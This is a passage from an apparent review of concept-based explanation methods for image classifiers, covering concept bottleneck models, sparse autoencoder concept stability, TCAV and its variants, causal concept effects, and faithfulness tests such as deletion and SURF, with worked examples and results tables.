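Discover-then-name is almost as accurate as the linear classifier, but bottlenecks filled with random concepts can also be accurate, so we can infer little about its concepts from this. DCBM loses six points of accuracy on ImageNet but performs better on unfamiliar styles. On paintings, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, its error rate was 44.6%, compared with 55.2% for discover-then-name. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, discover-then-name had the lower error rate, at 16.4% compared with 22.2%.

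Cagliyan and colleagues propose another way to avoid a fixed list. A vision-language model generates several captions for each image, a program deletes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone, so visual information can't bypass them. The concepts are the phrases whose removal most reduces the correct class's logit. The text classifier was 73.9% accurate on ImageNet and 76.9% on CUB. However, it is a neural network, so the step from caption to class is harder to interpret than a list of weights.

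### AnyBottle: keeping only the concepts a task needs

AnyBottle (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set of concepts for each task from the large pool in a sparse autoencoder, because a person can't realistically check thousands of them. An ordinary, opaque classifier on the same encoder acts as a teacher.

AnyBottle selects concepts in rounds. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far. It then takes the images with the largest remaining errors and looks for regions that the teacher relies on but the bottleneck ignores. Concepts that are active in those regions become candidates, and each gets the score

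|*cⱼ*ᵀ*R*| / |*cⱼ*|

where *cⱼ* lists the strength of concept *j* in every image and *R* contains the remaining errors. The concept that best accounts for these errors joins the set. In one run on ten easy ImageNet classes, round 11 added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Selection stops when the bottleneck is nearly as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

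The number of concepts can also vary between images. While training the final classifier, AnyBottle repeatedly picks a random number *l*, keeps the first *l* concepts that were selected, and sets the rest to zero. This teaches the classifier to work with any number of concepts. For a new image, it can add concepts one at a time and stop when it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence for a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear in a difficult photograph.

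On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full autoencoder. On the sixth, a set of skin lesion images in seven classes, it needed about half of the autoencoder's active concepts. Across all six, AnyBottle averaged 145 concepts, and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's. Choosing concepts at random took an average of 231 and put accuracy 2.1 points below the teacher's. The largest of the six tasks had 102 classes, so these results don't show how small a bottleneck for all of ImageNet could be.

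A smaller set of concepts can be named more carefully. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that can generate or edit images to test what a concept responds to, instead of taking the nearest word, and they recommend that a person check the results. The autoencoder still discovers the concepts, but the teacher determines which ones are kept, so if the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, AnyBottle will select a concept for water. It can't select a concept that the autoencoder never found.

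### How damaged images change the explanation

The experiments above mostly used clean photographs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed ICE, tested how camera and file faults affect these models. They built a DCBM, a label-free CBM and a PCBM on the same CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, using only clean images. They then ran the unchanged models on a clean and a corrupted version of each test image.

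The ten types of corruption were motion blur, random noise, file compression, fog and six simulated sensor faults, such as dead pixels, missing lines and blocked patches. Each type had five severities, and the table gives averages over all ten types at the harshest, where a blocked patch, for example, covers 30% of the image. The PCBM used the label-free CBM's word list on ImageNet but used labelled attributes on CUB.

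| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DCBM | 69.8% | 27% | 91% |
| ImageNet | Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 35% | 83% |
| ImageNet | PCBM | 72.0% | 32% | 82% |
| CUB | DCBM | 75.8% | 16% | 100% |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 75.1% | 23% | 94% |
| CUB | PCBM | 77.7% | 29% | 89% |

Random noise did the most damage, reducing accuracy to between 3% and 9%. The explanations changed even more often than the predictions. On average, fewer than two of the five highest-scoring concepts for an ImageNet photograph stayed in the top five. Even a patch covering 2% of the picture changed DCBM's top concept in 48% of ImageNet images, although accuracy fell only from 70% to 65%.

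CLIP's activations changed less. Even under the worst corruption, the cosine similarity between an ImageNet photograph's clean and corrupted activations averaged at least 0.59. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the direction of the activation and mainly damages the concept scores. This somewhat overstates how well the direction is preserved, since a cosine of 0.59 is an angle of about 54 degrees.

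### Why the softmax makes DCBM more sensitive

The concept scores changed most in DCBM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an extra step in their DCBM, which passes its 2,048 projections through a softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The scores then add up to 1, so they average 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. Because the projections are nearly equal before the softmax, a concept's score typically varies by only about 0.00001 between clean images.

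The model then standardises each score by subtracting its average over clean images and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviation is so small that dividing by it turns a tiny shift into a large one. For a photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. With a standard deviation of 0.00003, the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to "American egret".

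The corruption moved the score by almost three times its usual variation. Small numbers alone wouldn't cause this, because standardising cancels any change of units. The softmax can't explain most of the problem either, because the label-free CBM and the PCBM have no softmax and their top concept still changed in 82% to 83% of ImageNet images.

The softmax makes the problem harder to notice. DCBM's scores always add up to 1, and their overall spread barely changed under corruption, so an alarm based on the size of the scores would not go off. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the ranking of concepts instead.

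### Retraining on the most stable concepts

Some concepts are much more sensitive to corruption than others. Zhang and colleagues averaged the change in each concept's score, before any softmax, over all corruption types and severities. They removed the concepts whose scores changed most and retrained the final classifier on clean images. The table shows the results at the middle severity, in percentage points. Each loss is their clean accuracy minus their corrupted accuracy.

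| Model | Lost on ImageNet | Regained | Lost on CUB | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | 23.0 | n/a | 22.3 | n/a |
| Label-free CBM | 22.3 | 1.1 | 35.4 | 3.2 |
| PCBM | 22.3 | 0.7 | 26.9 | 1.8 |
| DCBM | 24.7 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Retraining on a random concept set of the same size never helped, so the gains come from choosing stable concepts rather than from using fewer. Retraining on the stable concepts lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points, except for the PCBM on CUB, which lost 1.6.

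On ImageNet, the classifier without concepts lost about as much accuracy as the bottlenecks did. Most of the damage to predictions must therefore already be in CLIP's activations, which limits how much any choice of concepts can help. On CUB, the bottlenecks lost more accuracy than the classifier without concepts, and removing unstable concepts helped more than it did on ImageNet.

DCBM's more stable concepts may give less detailed explanations. Its most stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its least stable were small, thin, blurry crops. A classifier that relies on the stable crops is more accurate on damaged images, but a concept for a whole cockatoo explains less than one for its crest.

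## Predefined or discovered concepts, and the data each needs

Some methods need a lot of human work before the analysis, and others need it afterwards. The table shows the work needed before and after for the six main methods and for three of the bottlenecks that need no concept labels. All the bottlenecks also need images with class labels to train their final classifier.

| Method | What people supply | Amount in the original work | What people do afterwards |
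|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | Pixel masks, or a yes-or-no label per image | Broden's labels for up to 1,189 concepts | Nothing further |
| TCAV | Example images of each concept | As few as 30 per concept | Check what the examples have in common |
| ACE | Images of the class | 50 per class | Name the concepts and judge their coherence |
| ConceptSHAP | Training images with class labels | 26,905 animal photographs | Name the concepts and judge their coherence |
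| CBM | Concept labels on every training image | 112 per bird photograph | Nothing further |
| PCBM | Example images, or words | 50 images with each concept and 50 without | Check that the directions suit the task images |
| Label-free CBM | Class names | One per class | Check the language model's list |
| Discover-then-name | A list of words | 20,000 words | Check the names |
| DCBM | Images of each class | 50 per class | Name the concepts, if names are wanted |

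CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million values. Annotators made fewer separate decisions than that, because each of the 28 questions about a photograph covered about eleven attributes.

A CAV needs far less labelled data. The experiments in *FastCAV* used 60 images of each concept and 60 random images, which need no labels. At that rate, 312 attributes would need 18,720 labels, about 1/200 of CUB's total. Finding the images can take longer than labelling them, though. If an attribute appears in one bird photograph in 100, someone has to look through about 6,000 photographs to find 60 examples.

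With example images, a PCBM needs about as much concept data as TCAV, and ACE needs none. These figures don't support the 2024 review by Shams Khoozani and colleagues, which rates PCBM as the only data-efficient method of the six. PCBM's advantage is that, with CLIP, it can use words instead of example images.

### One classifier, two probe datasets

Predefined concepts depend on the images that define them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured this dependence by explaining one ResNet18, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

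Each explanation consisted of the concepts with the largest weights in a linear classifier fitted to predict the network's answers from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the ADE20k labels gave "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while the Pascal labels gave "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", the Pascal explanation included "dog" and "tyre".

Next they labelled 123 filters with Network Dissection. The two datasets gave very different labels to 60 of the filters (main text) or 69 (appendix). For example, one filter was "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that such filters respond to both concepts, because only 7 of the 69 passed the usual IoU threshold of 0.04 for both labels. But that check is weak for rare concepts. A filter's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% can't reach an IoU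 of 0.04, even if the filter responds to every example of it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset. The CAVs detected their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.08 or 0.09 (the text and a table differ slightly). Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The two CAVs for "ceiling" were somewhat alike, with a cosine of 0.27, while those for "rock" were unrelated, at −0.02. They compared only the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the TCAV scores would differ.

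The likely cause is that the datasets contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the limit of what any explanation from these datasets could achieve. They retrained the network's final layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer could use all the network's features, not just named concepts, yet it matched only 63.7% of the predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a concept bottleneck on CUB, where the probe images resemble the training images, the figure was 89.3%. The researchers recommend choosing a probe dataset similar to the classifier's training data, but few labelled datasets exist.

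### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they help explain, as one might expect if a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a ResNet18's activations, then scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision. This measures how often a detector's positive predictions are correct, adjusted as if all concepts and classes were equally common.

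The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The concept scores are so low partly because the measure is strict. On CUB, it treats each concept as present in one image in 200. If a detector found 90% of those images and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, only 13% of the images it flagged would contain the concept. But the classes are scored the same way, so this doesn't explain the gap between concepts and classes.

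The problem also affects the concepts that explanations use. For each of ten scene classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the five concepts ranked most important by a method that splits predictions into concept directions. By their published scores, 36 of these 50 concepts were harder to learn than the class they explained, including all five for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen".

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict, because several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer. If three independent clues are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, since a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on existing activations. Still, a concept that is hard to learn is a reason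 to doubt an explanation, because the network may be recognising the bathroom in some other way and the toilet may merely be correlated with it.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to test whether people can use explanations that list concepts. One explanation in the study lists 37 concepts for a bedroom, starting with +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table" and +1.3 for "sky". Participants saw a photo and a list of concepts, ticked the concepts they could see in the photo, and chose which of four classes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

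| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | n/a | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the researchers worked out the predicted class from the boxes that participants ticked. They used only photographs for which ticking the correct boxes gives the network's answer, so every error came from misjudging concepts. The concept groups' lead over participants shown example images is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points and only 25 people in most groups.

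Participants also chose how many concepts they would want, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each length of explanation got right. Given five options, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit reflects participants' preferences, not a collapse in performance, since nobody had to work with 64 concepts. Recognition had already fallen by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts. A label-free CBM, with 25 to 35 weights per class, is roughly at this limit, and the full list of 112 concepts in a bird CBM far exceeds it.

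### Naming discovered concepts and judging their coherence

Discovering concepts avoids having to choose a probe dataset with concept labels, but someone still has to interpret the results. The people who tested ACE found its clusters coherent but often disagreed about what to name them. In discover-then-name, the concept names changed with the word list.

One difficulty is that a discovered concept may not match any common word. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found 16,000 concepts in DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. One concept was active on the shadows of dogs, another on the edges of petals, and a third on barbers but not their customers. A person who saw only a few of the images might call the third one "barber shop", which would wrongly include the customers.

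The right level of detail for concepts is also unclear. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) compared two ways of finding concepts in CLIP. One gave a single concept that responded to beer-related objects, while the other gave separate concepts for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Enlarging the second method's set of concepts fourfold turned one concept for golden retrievers into six, including fur, tails and muzzles. A broad set and a detailed set may both be coherent, so coherence alone isn't enough to choose which one to report.

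### Getting the same concepts twice

A further problem is that a second run may find different concepts. Fel and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the random starting values. They paired the concepts of two runs one to one and calculated

stability = (1/*n*) · Σ cos(*dᵢ*, *d*′ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of concepts, *dᵢ* is a concept's direction in one run and *d*′ᵢ is its partner in the other. The pairing is the one that makes the result as large as possible, and identical sets score 1. The table gives results for DINOv2, with the share of the variation in the activations that each method reproduces.

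| Method | Stability | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.71 | 84% |
| TopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest concepts for each activation | 0.54 | 90% |
| Convex NMF, a relative of the method in ICE and CRAFT | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts recur between runs and half are new. But the average would be the same if every concept had shifted by a similar amount. Either way, the main concepts an analyst reports for "rabbit" from one run may not appear in the next. In one example, the second most important rabbit concept had no close match in another run.

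To improve stability, the archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, it averages 32,000 K-means centres of those activations, and a relaxed version allows small deviations from that average. This seems to combine the stability of older methods with the accuracy of an SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that the archetypal constraint makes SAEs more stable across runs. Every archetypal run starts from the same K-means centres, so the directions are identical before training, while ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between the directions from two runs, which is 0 for identical sets, on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits. It was 0.43 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.24 for archetypal ones. When they gave the ordinary SAEs the same K-means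 start, it fell to 0.07. The shared start therefore explains the stability, and the archetypal constraint reduced it.

They also trained archetypal SAEs from different starting points, though only on a language model. The runs became more similar during training, but more slowly than runs of ordinary SAEs did. The image test covers only one class, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere. But it does undermine the stability score of 0.93 as evidence that the concepts are really in the network, because two runs that start from the same point can agree only because of that shared start.

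Choi and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the encoder, the part of an SAE that estimates all the concept strengths in one step. Their method, ConSDL, instead estimates the strengths by solving a small optimisation problem for each activation, and then updates the directions. It also penalises similar directions that are active together. On CLIP, about 9,000 of its 12,288 directions recurred across runs with a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary SAE. Its stability averaged 0.84 over two vision and two language models, only slightly better than the best competing method. Training also takes more computation. In artificial data with known concepts, methods that were more consistent between runs also recovered more of the true concepts, but Choi and colleagues note that consistency doesn't prove a concept is real.

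Instability may also matter less than the raw scores suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable directions carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable ones have little effect. Groups of unstable directions often span the same subspace in each run. For example, one run might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might find (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are different directions but span the same plane. This supports MCD's choice of subspaces as concepts, although a plane is harder to name than a direction.

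Even a close match between directions doesn't guarantee that two concepts do the same thing, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a concept from a vision model's activations, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if

|change from partner − change from original|² / |change from original|² ≤ 0.25

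with both squares summed over all test images. A partner with the same effect at half the strength would just pass. Across three combinations of model, layer and SAE size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, compared with none when Li shuffled the partners. Li also wanted to know whether matched concepts keep the same name, but the available object labels covered too few of them to tell.

### The case for each kind of concept

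The main argument for discovery is that people will fail to think of the concepts a model uses, such as ACE's basketball jerseys and DINOv2's dog shadows. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further, arguing that people and machines have different concepts, so people will need to invent words for some of the machines' concepts. In their demonstrations, they only taught a language model new words for human ideas, such as the length of an answer, so the results don't show that people can learn a machine's concepts. Even Kim and colleagues ended their TCAV paper by suggesting looking for ways to identify concepts automatically.

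The opposing argument is that without human labels, nothing fixes what a discovered concept means. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call models that learn concepts without labels "low-trust" because people have no control over the concepts and must interpret them themselves. The example of the plane above supports this concern, because both pairs of directions reproduce every activation equally well, so an algorithm needs another rule to choose between them. A sparse autoencoder favors the pair with the smaller total strength, a criterion unrelated to what people find meaningful.

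However, labels determine a concept's meaning less than this argument assumes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for the same word, and Sinha and Zhang themselves describe an experiment in which bottleneck models still predicted concepts when the relevant part of the image was covered. A label gives the intended meaning of a score, but someone has to check that the score matches it. Predefined concepts have the advantage that new labelled images can reveal a wrong score, whereas a discovered concept has no intended meaning to test until someone names it.

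Predefined concepts suit tasks where people already know which concepts they want to examine. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on gender can test this with existing labelled photographs of faces, as Kim and colleagues suggest. A radiologist who wants to correct a score needs concepts with agreed meanings, such as bone spurs. Discovery is better for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, or for studying a model that outperforms people and may use signs they have missed. It is a poor basis for claiming that a model does *not* use a concept, since a run may miss concepts that the model uses.

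For a safety check, it makes sense to combine discovered and predefined concepts. An analyst can run discovery from several random starts, name the concepts that recur, collect new images of each from the classifier's own domain, and test them as predefined concepts. If discovery suggests that a skin cancer classifier responds to rulers in the photographs, the analyst can test this with a few dozen new photographs, some with rulers and some without. This takes far less work than labelling every training image.

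## Local and global explanations, and whether importance scores match the model

Suppose a classifier computes its zebra logit from two concept scores:

zebra logit = 2 × stripes + 1 × grass

Image A is a close-up that scores 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, so its logit is 7. Image B shows a distant zebra on a wide plain and scores 1 for stripes and 4 for grass, so its logit is 6. An analyst could report any of the following numbers as a concept's importance.

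| Measure | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit of image A | 6 | 1 |
| Contribution to the logit of image B | 2 | 4 |
| Average contribution | 4 | 2.5 |
| Derivative of the logit, in both images | 2 | 1 |
| TCAV score | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every number in the table is correct, but each row leaves something out. The contributions completely explain the logit for a single image, with stripes accounting for six sevenths of it in image A and a third in image B. But an analyst who looked only at image B would think that the classifier recognises zebras mainly by grass. The averages put stripes ahead but don't show that grass mattered more in image B. Contributions can also cancel out when averaged, so a concept that adds 3 to half of the logits and subtracts 3 from the other half has an average contribution of zero.

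The derivatives don't depend on how much of a concept an image contains, so even a photograph without stripes would have a derivative of 2 for stripes. TCAV keeps only the signs of the derivatives, so stripes and grass get the same score. The gradual votes of α-TCAV wouldn't distinguish them either. Schnoor and colleagues derive one version of their score that estimates the probability that a concept's derivative is positive, given the noise in the CAV. This measures certainty about the derivative's sign rather than its size, and an analyst can be equally certain that stripes and grass both raise the logit.

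### Which methods explain an image, a class or both

| Method | For one image | For a whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | Where the concept appears | How well the filters detect it |
| TCAV | Derivative | Share of positive derivatives |
| ACE | n/a | TCAV score |
| ConceptSHAP | n/a | Share of the recovered accuracy |
| ICE | Contributions to the logit | Weights |
| CRAFT | A heatmap for each concept | Sobol index |
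| CBM with a linear class model | Contributions to the logit | Weights |
| PCBM | Contributions to the logit | Weights |

Neither of Net2Vec's entries is an importance score. The 2024 review by Shams Khoozani and colleagues rates TCAV "no" for local explanation. TCAV's derivative does describe a single image, but crudely, since images A and B have the same derivative. The review also rates the CBM "no" for global explanation. That rating fits the knee x-ray models, whose class model has three layers, but not a linear class model, whose weights (2 and 1 in the example) apply to every image.

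A summary of a class can keep more local detail than an average does. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the most important concept in each image. A concept's prevalence is the share of a class's images in which it comes first, and its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images. In the zebra example, stripes and grass each have a prevalence of 50%. For the class "lemon" in a ResNet-50, the texture of the peel came first in 90% of the images, while a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. The same analysis helped to explain mistakes, such as the network labelling an orange "lemon" because of its peel and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape.

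*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get local contributions from an ordinary trained network. The method starts from the logit and divides it among the activations of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. The part that passes through one filter is that filter's contribution, and tracing that part to the pixels gives a heatmap of where it comes from. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. The new method also found two filters for dots on the bird's body, and the dotted texture contributed more than anything on the head.

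Achtibat and colleagues show what a filter stands for by displaying the images in which it contributed most to the class, rather than those in which it was most active. The names "dots" and "black eyes" are still their own interpretations of those images. The method also treats each filter as one concept, although Net2Vec found filters that respond to several.

### Joining TCAV with integrated gradients

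A derivative only describes a small step from the current image. If a network already gives a zebra photograph a probability of 0.99, more stripes can hardly raise it, even if stripes are the reason it is so high. Integrated gradients, a standard method for pixels, addresses this by starting from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and adding up the gradient along the path to the actual image. Schrouff and colleagues apply the same idea to concepts. For an image with activations *a*, a baseline with activations *a*′ and a CAV *v*, their score is

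ICS = [ (*a* − *a*′) · *v* ] × ∫₀¹ ∇*h*ₖ(*a*′ + *t*(*a* − *a*′)) · *v* d*t*

ICS stands for integrated conceptual sensitivity. The bracket measures how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline, and the integral is the average derivative along the path. With a baseline of (0, 0), the score for stripes in image A is 3 × 2 = 6, the same as its contribution. Averaging the scores over a class's images gives a global score, which would be 4 for stripes and 2.5 for grass.

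The result depends on the baseline. If it were (1, 0), stripes would get a score of 4 in image A and 0 in image B. One baseline Schrouff and colleagues propose is the image's own activations with some of the concept subtracted. The score is then the output before the subtraction minus the output after it.

The scores for different concepts also don't have to add up to the change in output. Suppose an analyst adds a third concept that overlaps with stripes and has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Its score in image A is 3 × 2.2 = 6.6. Together with the 6 for stripes, that makes 12.6, which is more than the whole logit of 7.

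In the experiment with coloured bars, colour was irrelevant but passed TCAV's significance test. The new score for colour was close to zero, and the score for orientation was correctly close to 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. The method was less successful in large networks with few example images, where scores could fall below 0.1%. Adding examples made by flipping images or changing their colours and contrast improved the results in most layers.

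Schrouff and colleagues also tested the class "basketball" in the last layer of an EfficientNet. TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey the maximum score of 1.0, while the new score ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV also gave high scores to concepts for gender (0.85) and race (0.91), whereas the new scores for both were indistinguishable from those of meaningless CAVs. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

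They then asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, those with global explanations 65%, and those with global and local explanations 82%. The questions were about single images, many chosen to be difficult, so the study was a poor test of global explanations.

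Participants may also have inferred the answer from the local scores. These describe how the zebra probability changes from a baseline, so they tend to be near zero when the network rejects "zebra". Some participants wondered whether zeros meant rejection. If everyone had read zeros that way, accuracy should also have risen sharply on the network's mistakes, but there it rose only from 68% to 74%.

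### When concepts occur together

A CAV can make a concept seem important because the concept often appears alongside another that affects the network's output, as with "red" and "triangle" in the generated shapes. Suppose a network gives stripes a weight of 2 and grass a weight of 0, but many of the example photographs for grass contain zebras. The CAV for grass might then point along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The derivative along it is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every image, so grass gets a TCAV score of 1.0 although it has no effect on the output.

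Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose measuring what happens when someone actually changes the concept:

CaCE = E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1) ] − E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0) ]

Here *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output for image *I*, and E is the average over images. do(*C* = 1) means putting the concept into every image while leaving everything else unchanged, and do(*C* = 0) means taking it out. This differs from comparing existing photographs with and without grass, which may also differ in how many zebras they contain.

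The researchers tested this on the coloured bars that Schrouff and colleagues later reused. They trained a network to recognise orientation from images in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Switching a bar's colour didn't change the network's prediction, so the true effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

They repeated the test with other proportions, and with photographs of bathrooms and showers that sometimes had an object pasted in. They could compute the true effect in both cases because they controlled how the images were made. The table also gives an estimate from a generative model, a network trained to produce images with or without the concept.

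| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Estimate | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

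The gap between TCAV and the true effect is smaller than it looks, because Goyal and colleagues treat a TCAV score of 0 as no effect when the neutral value is 0.5. The high scores may also arise because the CAV for colour absorbed some orientation, or because the network had a tiny sensitivity to colour that became a large score when TCAV counted only signs. Either way, a TCAV score near 1.0 is compatible with a true effect anywhere between 0 and 0.69.

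Few analysts can control how their images are made, so in practice they would need the generative model. Training one takes concept labels, and the model can mix up concepts that occur together, for example by drawing cars instead of bicycles. A second estimate, made by redrawing real photographs with the concept switched, was often much too low. For the most biased bars, it was 0.30 instead of 0.58.

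Redrawing does, however, explain single predictions. In one example, a classifier was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a person with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, which fell to 0.40 after the generative model removed the glasses.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

Most methods that discover concepts can't rely on such controlled changes, so researchers usually test their importance scores by deletion. They remove the most important concept, then the next, and record how quickly the logit or the accuracy falls. Bhusal and colleagues use this test and its reverse, insertion, which starts from blank activations and adds the concepts back. Both tests remain common. Elisha and colleagues use them to evaluate their concept heatmaps, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts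 with removing random ones.

For image B, ranking the concepts by contribution puts grass first, so the logit falls from 6 to 2 and then to 0. Ranking them by derivative puts stripes first, so the logit falls from 6 to 4 and then to 0. By this test, the contribution ranking is the better explanation because the logit falls faster.

Fel and colleagues prove that ranking concepts by contribution is the best possible strategy when the concepts come from the last activations before the logits. In that case, deleting a concept subtracts its contribution from the logit regardless of which other concepts remain, so deleting the largest contribution first lowers the logit fastest. Integrated gradients and three other standard methods all produce this ranking. CRAFT's Sobol index may not, because it does not account for sign. It can rank a concept that contributes −5 above one that contributes 3,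 even though deleting the −5 concept raises the logit.

But the proof holds for any set of directions, including meaningless ones, so an ideal ranking is not evidence that the concepts are right. The test can also miss what the concepts leave out. Suppose the body shape of the zebra in image A adds another 10 to the logit, for a total of 17, but the explanation lists only stripes and grass. If the test uses activations rebuilt from those two concepts, the logit starts at 7 and falls to 1 and then 0, so the result doesn't reveal the missing 10.

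Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026) add two objections. First, it is often unclear how to delete a concept. Researchers usually set its score to zero, but if photographs without grass typically score 2 for "grass", zero doesn't mean "no grass". Second, deletion can produce activations that no real photograph would, the same problem as with ACE's grey patches. Other researchers have altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

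Results are also hard to compare across papers because each deletes concepts differently. ACE covers a concept's pixels with grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets concept scores to zero.

### Rebuilding the logits by multiplying and adding

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), treats an explanation as a recipe for computing the logits. For each class *i*, it takes

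*ŷᵢ* = Σₖ αᵢₖ · *pᵢₖ*

where *pᵢₖ* is the amount of concept *k* in the image and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance for the class. This is called a linear surrogate because it stands in for the model and only multiplies and adds. It has nothing to train, and readers could do the same calculation themselves.

In the zebra example, importances of 2 and 1 give the correct logits, 7 for image A and 6 for image B. Using the TCAV scores of 1.0 and 1.0 instead would give 4 and 5. Both would be too low, and image B would wrongly score higher than image A.

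SURF compares the rebuilt outputs with the model's in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between their logits across all classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences after both sets of logits are converted into probabilities. If the model gives zebra, horse and cow probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2. This error is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no class has a probability above 0 in both.

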